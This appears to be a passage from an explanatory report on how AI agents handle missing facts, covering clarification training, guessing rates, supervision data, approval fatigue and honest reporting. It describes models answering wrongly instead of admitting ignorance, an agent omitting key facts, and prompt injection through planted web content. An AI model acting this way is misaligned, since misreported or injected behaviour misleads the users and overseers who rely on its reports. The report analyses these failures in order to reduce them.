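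Training seems to be necessary because instructions alone work badly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to seek clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the reply helps:

reward = log *p*(right answer | request and reply) − log *p*(right answer | request alone)

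If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 80 per cent, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 20 per cent, the reward is zero. A separate reward trains the model to decide when to ask. Li and colleagues tested the method on question answering, where a wrong answer does not result in actions such as sending an email or spending money.

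### When several agents each hold part of the facts

These tests involved one agent and one user. If the manager, the finance officer and the speaker each have an agent, a fact that one agent needs may be in another agent's files, so the agents have to exchange information.

Suppose the three agents must choose between two venues for next year's event. All three know three advantages of the first venue and one of the second. Each also knows one advantage of the second venue that the others don't. One has found a discount, another step-free access, and the third a direct train. Each agent therefore counts three advantages for the first venue and two for the second, and votes for the first. Together they know four advantages of the second venue, so they have chosen the worse one.

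Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and it occurs in human committees too. The manager would probably find three matching votes reassuring, though all three rest on the same shared facts. A better procedure is for each agent to list the information only it has before the vote. However, the finance officer's agent may not be free to reveal the budget. It could still report that one venue is unsuitable without giving the reason, but the other agents would have to accept this without being able to check it.

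Agents can also turn a guess into an apparent fact by passing it on. Suppose the hotel agent assumes that the speaker arrives on 13 May and writes the date in the shared plan. A second agent reads the plan and books a dinner for that evening. A third checks that the hotel and dinner dates match and orders a taxi. The manager sees three bookings that seem to confirm the date, but all of them are based on one guess. If agents drop the word "assumed" in one hand-off out of five, the word survives three hand-offs only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The label therefore needs its own field in the shared plan, so that agents can't lose it when they shorten the text.

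### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they answer a factual question wrongly instead of admitting that they do not know. Its test has 3,000 questions with open answers and allows no tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

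wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

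| Model and effort setting | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |

OpenAI's rate had improved sharply, from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, before it rose again. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured both figures in September, before the questions were updated.

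A model's guessing rate is its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it does not answer correctly. The rate does not measure how much a model knows or how often it is wrong overall. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That implies a guessing rate of 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 per cent.

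Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered. Fable gets 21 more right and about 7 more wrong. Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

Developers may have encouraged models to guess by the way they test them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues argue in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance, because only a guess has a chance of being marked correct. Their test deducts points for wrong answers.

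These rates are only indirect evidence about agents. An agent can often find a public fact by searching, but it could not have found the speaker's arrival date that way. A model that guesses at a historical date may still ask about a hotel booking.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. The most detailed data came from use of Claude Code, a programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026.

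By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

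Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that watching suits programming better than most work, because people can test code before they release it. Interrupting an agent that has already emailed a customer cannot undo the email.

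Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or to correct it (32 per cent of interruptions). When the agent stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent and to get approval in 11 per cent. Users evidently often supplied facts that the agent had not asked for.

The agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. This suggests that it has some ability to detect its own uncertainty. But the study did not establish whether it asked at the right moments, and it could have asked many needless questions and still missed the important one.

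Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by its customers' agents. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, though complex tasks probably contain more assumptions to check. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible.

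Approving every request is unsafe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the requests, because a careful person would also approve 93 per cent if that many were harmless.

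Some companies now let software decide which actions need a person. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs a classifier on actions that its fixed rules do not cover. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of these and explains why, so that the agent can try something safer. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Willison, a programmer, prefers Anthropic's automatic mode to constant prompts, but points out that the mode would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases in a controlled study.

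Such classifiers would do little for the charity's events manager. Booking a hotel room is a permitted, ordinary action, and a check for dangerous behaviour is not designed to catch a wrong date.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's instructions and the developer's outrank the user's. Models should also work to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

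Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the guideline closest to the hotel case: models should state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". This guideline belongs to the lowest level of the Model Spec, so developers and users can override it. A company could therefore configure an agent never to ask, and the agent's users might not know.

OpenAI does not want its models to pursue their own idea of the public good when their instructions run out. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously, though the Model Spec's preamble can help when it is unclear how to apply a rule. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues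 that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this advice, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports the advice.

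Publishing guidance doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's newest model, that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions. If it is right, getting better at hard tasks does not by itself make a model better at recognising that a fact is missing.

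### When to ask and when to assume

Whether "when appropriate" applies to the speaker's hotel depends on the drawbacks of asking and the harm a mistake would do. Pu and colleagues note that asking interrupts the person, delays the work, and erodes trust if the agent does it too often. But *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that an agent that acts too early can make irreversible mistakes.

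Suppose a question takes five minutes of the manager's time, and a wrong booking that nobody notices takes an hour to put right. Reading a stated assumption takes one minute. If the assumption is wrong, the manager notices nine times out of ten and spends ten minutes correcting it. With *p* as the probability that the assumption is wrong, the expected times in minutes are

asking: 5

guessing silently: 60*p*

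stating the assumption: 1 + *p*(0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60) = 1 + 15*p*

If *p* is 20 per cent, asking takes 5 minutes, guessing silently takes 12 and stating the assumption takes 4. Stating the assumption is fastest when *p* is between about 2 and 27 per cent. Below that range the agent should guess silently, and above it the agent should ask.

This result depends on the manager reading the report and being able to undo the booking. If the manager notices only half of the wrong assumptions, stating this one takes an average of 8 minutes, so asking is better. If the room is non-refundable and a correction takes an hour even when the manager notices, stating the assumption takes 13 minutes, which is worse than guessing silently. The agent should then ask before it pays, or it could book a refundable room, which may cost a little more but gives the manager time to correct the date.

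Asking about every detail wastes time when an agent has many small ones to settle. If a task has 20 details and the agent's assumption about each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, asking about all of them takes 100 minutes and guessing silently takes an average of 24, but there is a one-in-three chance that at least one guess is wrong. The agent could list all its assumptions, but the manager is more likely to overlook the arrival date in a list of 20 than in a list of three. The agent should put the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong at the top and leave the rest in a record the manager can open.

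An agent that works overnight and stops at 1 a.m. to ask a question may wait eight hours for an answer. It can reduce this delay by checking for missing information before it starts, asking its questions together, and continuing with the parts of the task that do not depend on the answers.

### Observed, inferred and unknown

An honest report lets the manager see which statements rest on evidence and which fill a gap. For the hotel, it could have three parts:

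| Status | What the agent reports | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The hotel's confirmation shows one room for the night of 13 May at £128, with free cancellation until 6 May | Open the confirmation |
| Inferred | The speaker arrives on 13 May, because the talk is at 9 a.m. the next day | Correct the date |
| Unknown | Whether the speaker needs a step-free room; the agent searched the event folder but not the manager's email | Ask the speaker |

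Each observation needs a source and a date, because the agent may have read the £150 limit in a spreadsheet that the finance officer replaced last month. It should also distinguish what it did from what happened as a result, because sending an email to the speaker does not show that the speaker read it. If the agent reports that it found no access requirements, it has to include where it looked so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

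Outside content needs particular care. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. If an agent reads on a web page that the speaker's hotel has closed and is offered a replacement there, it has observed only that the page contains this claim.

Agents can also omit things or label them wrongly. In one of its coding tests, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers. The harness keeps its own log of the pages and files the agent opened, so software could compare the report with this log and flag any "observed" statement that has no matching source. This check could not establish whether an inference was correct, but it could stop the agent from presenting the arrival date as something it had read.
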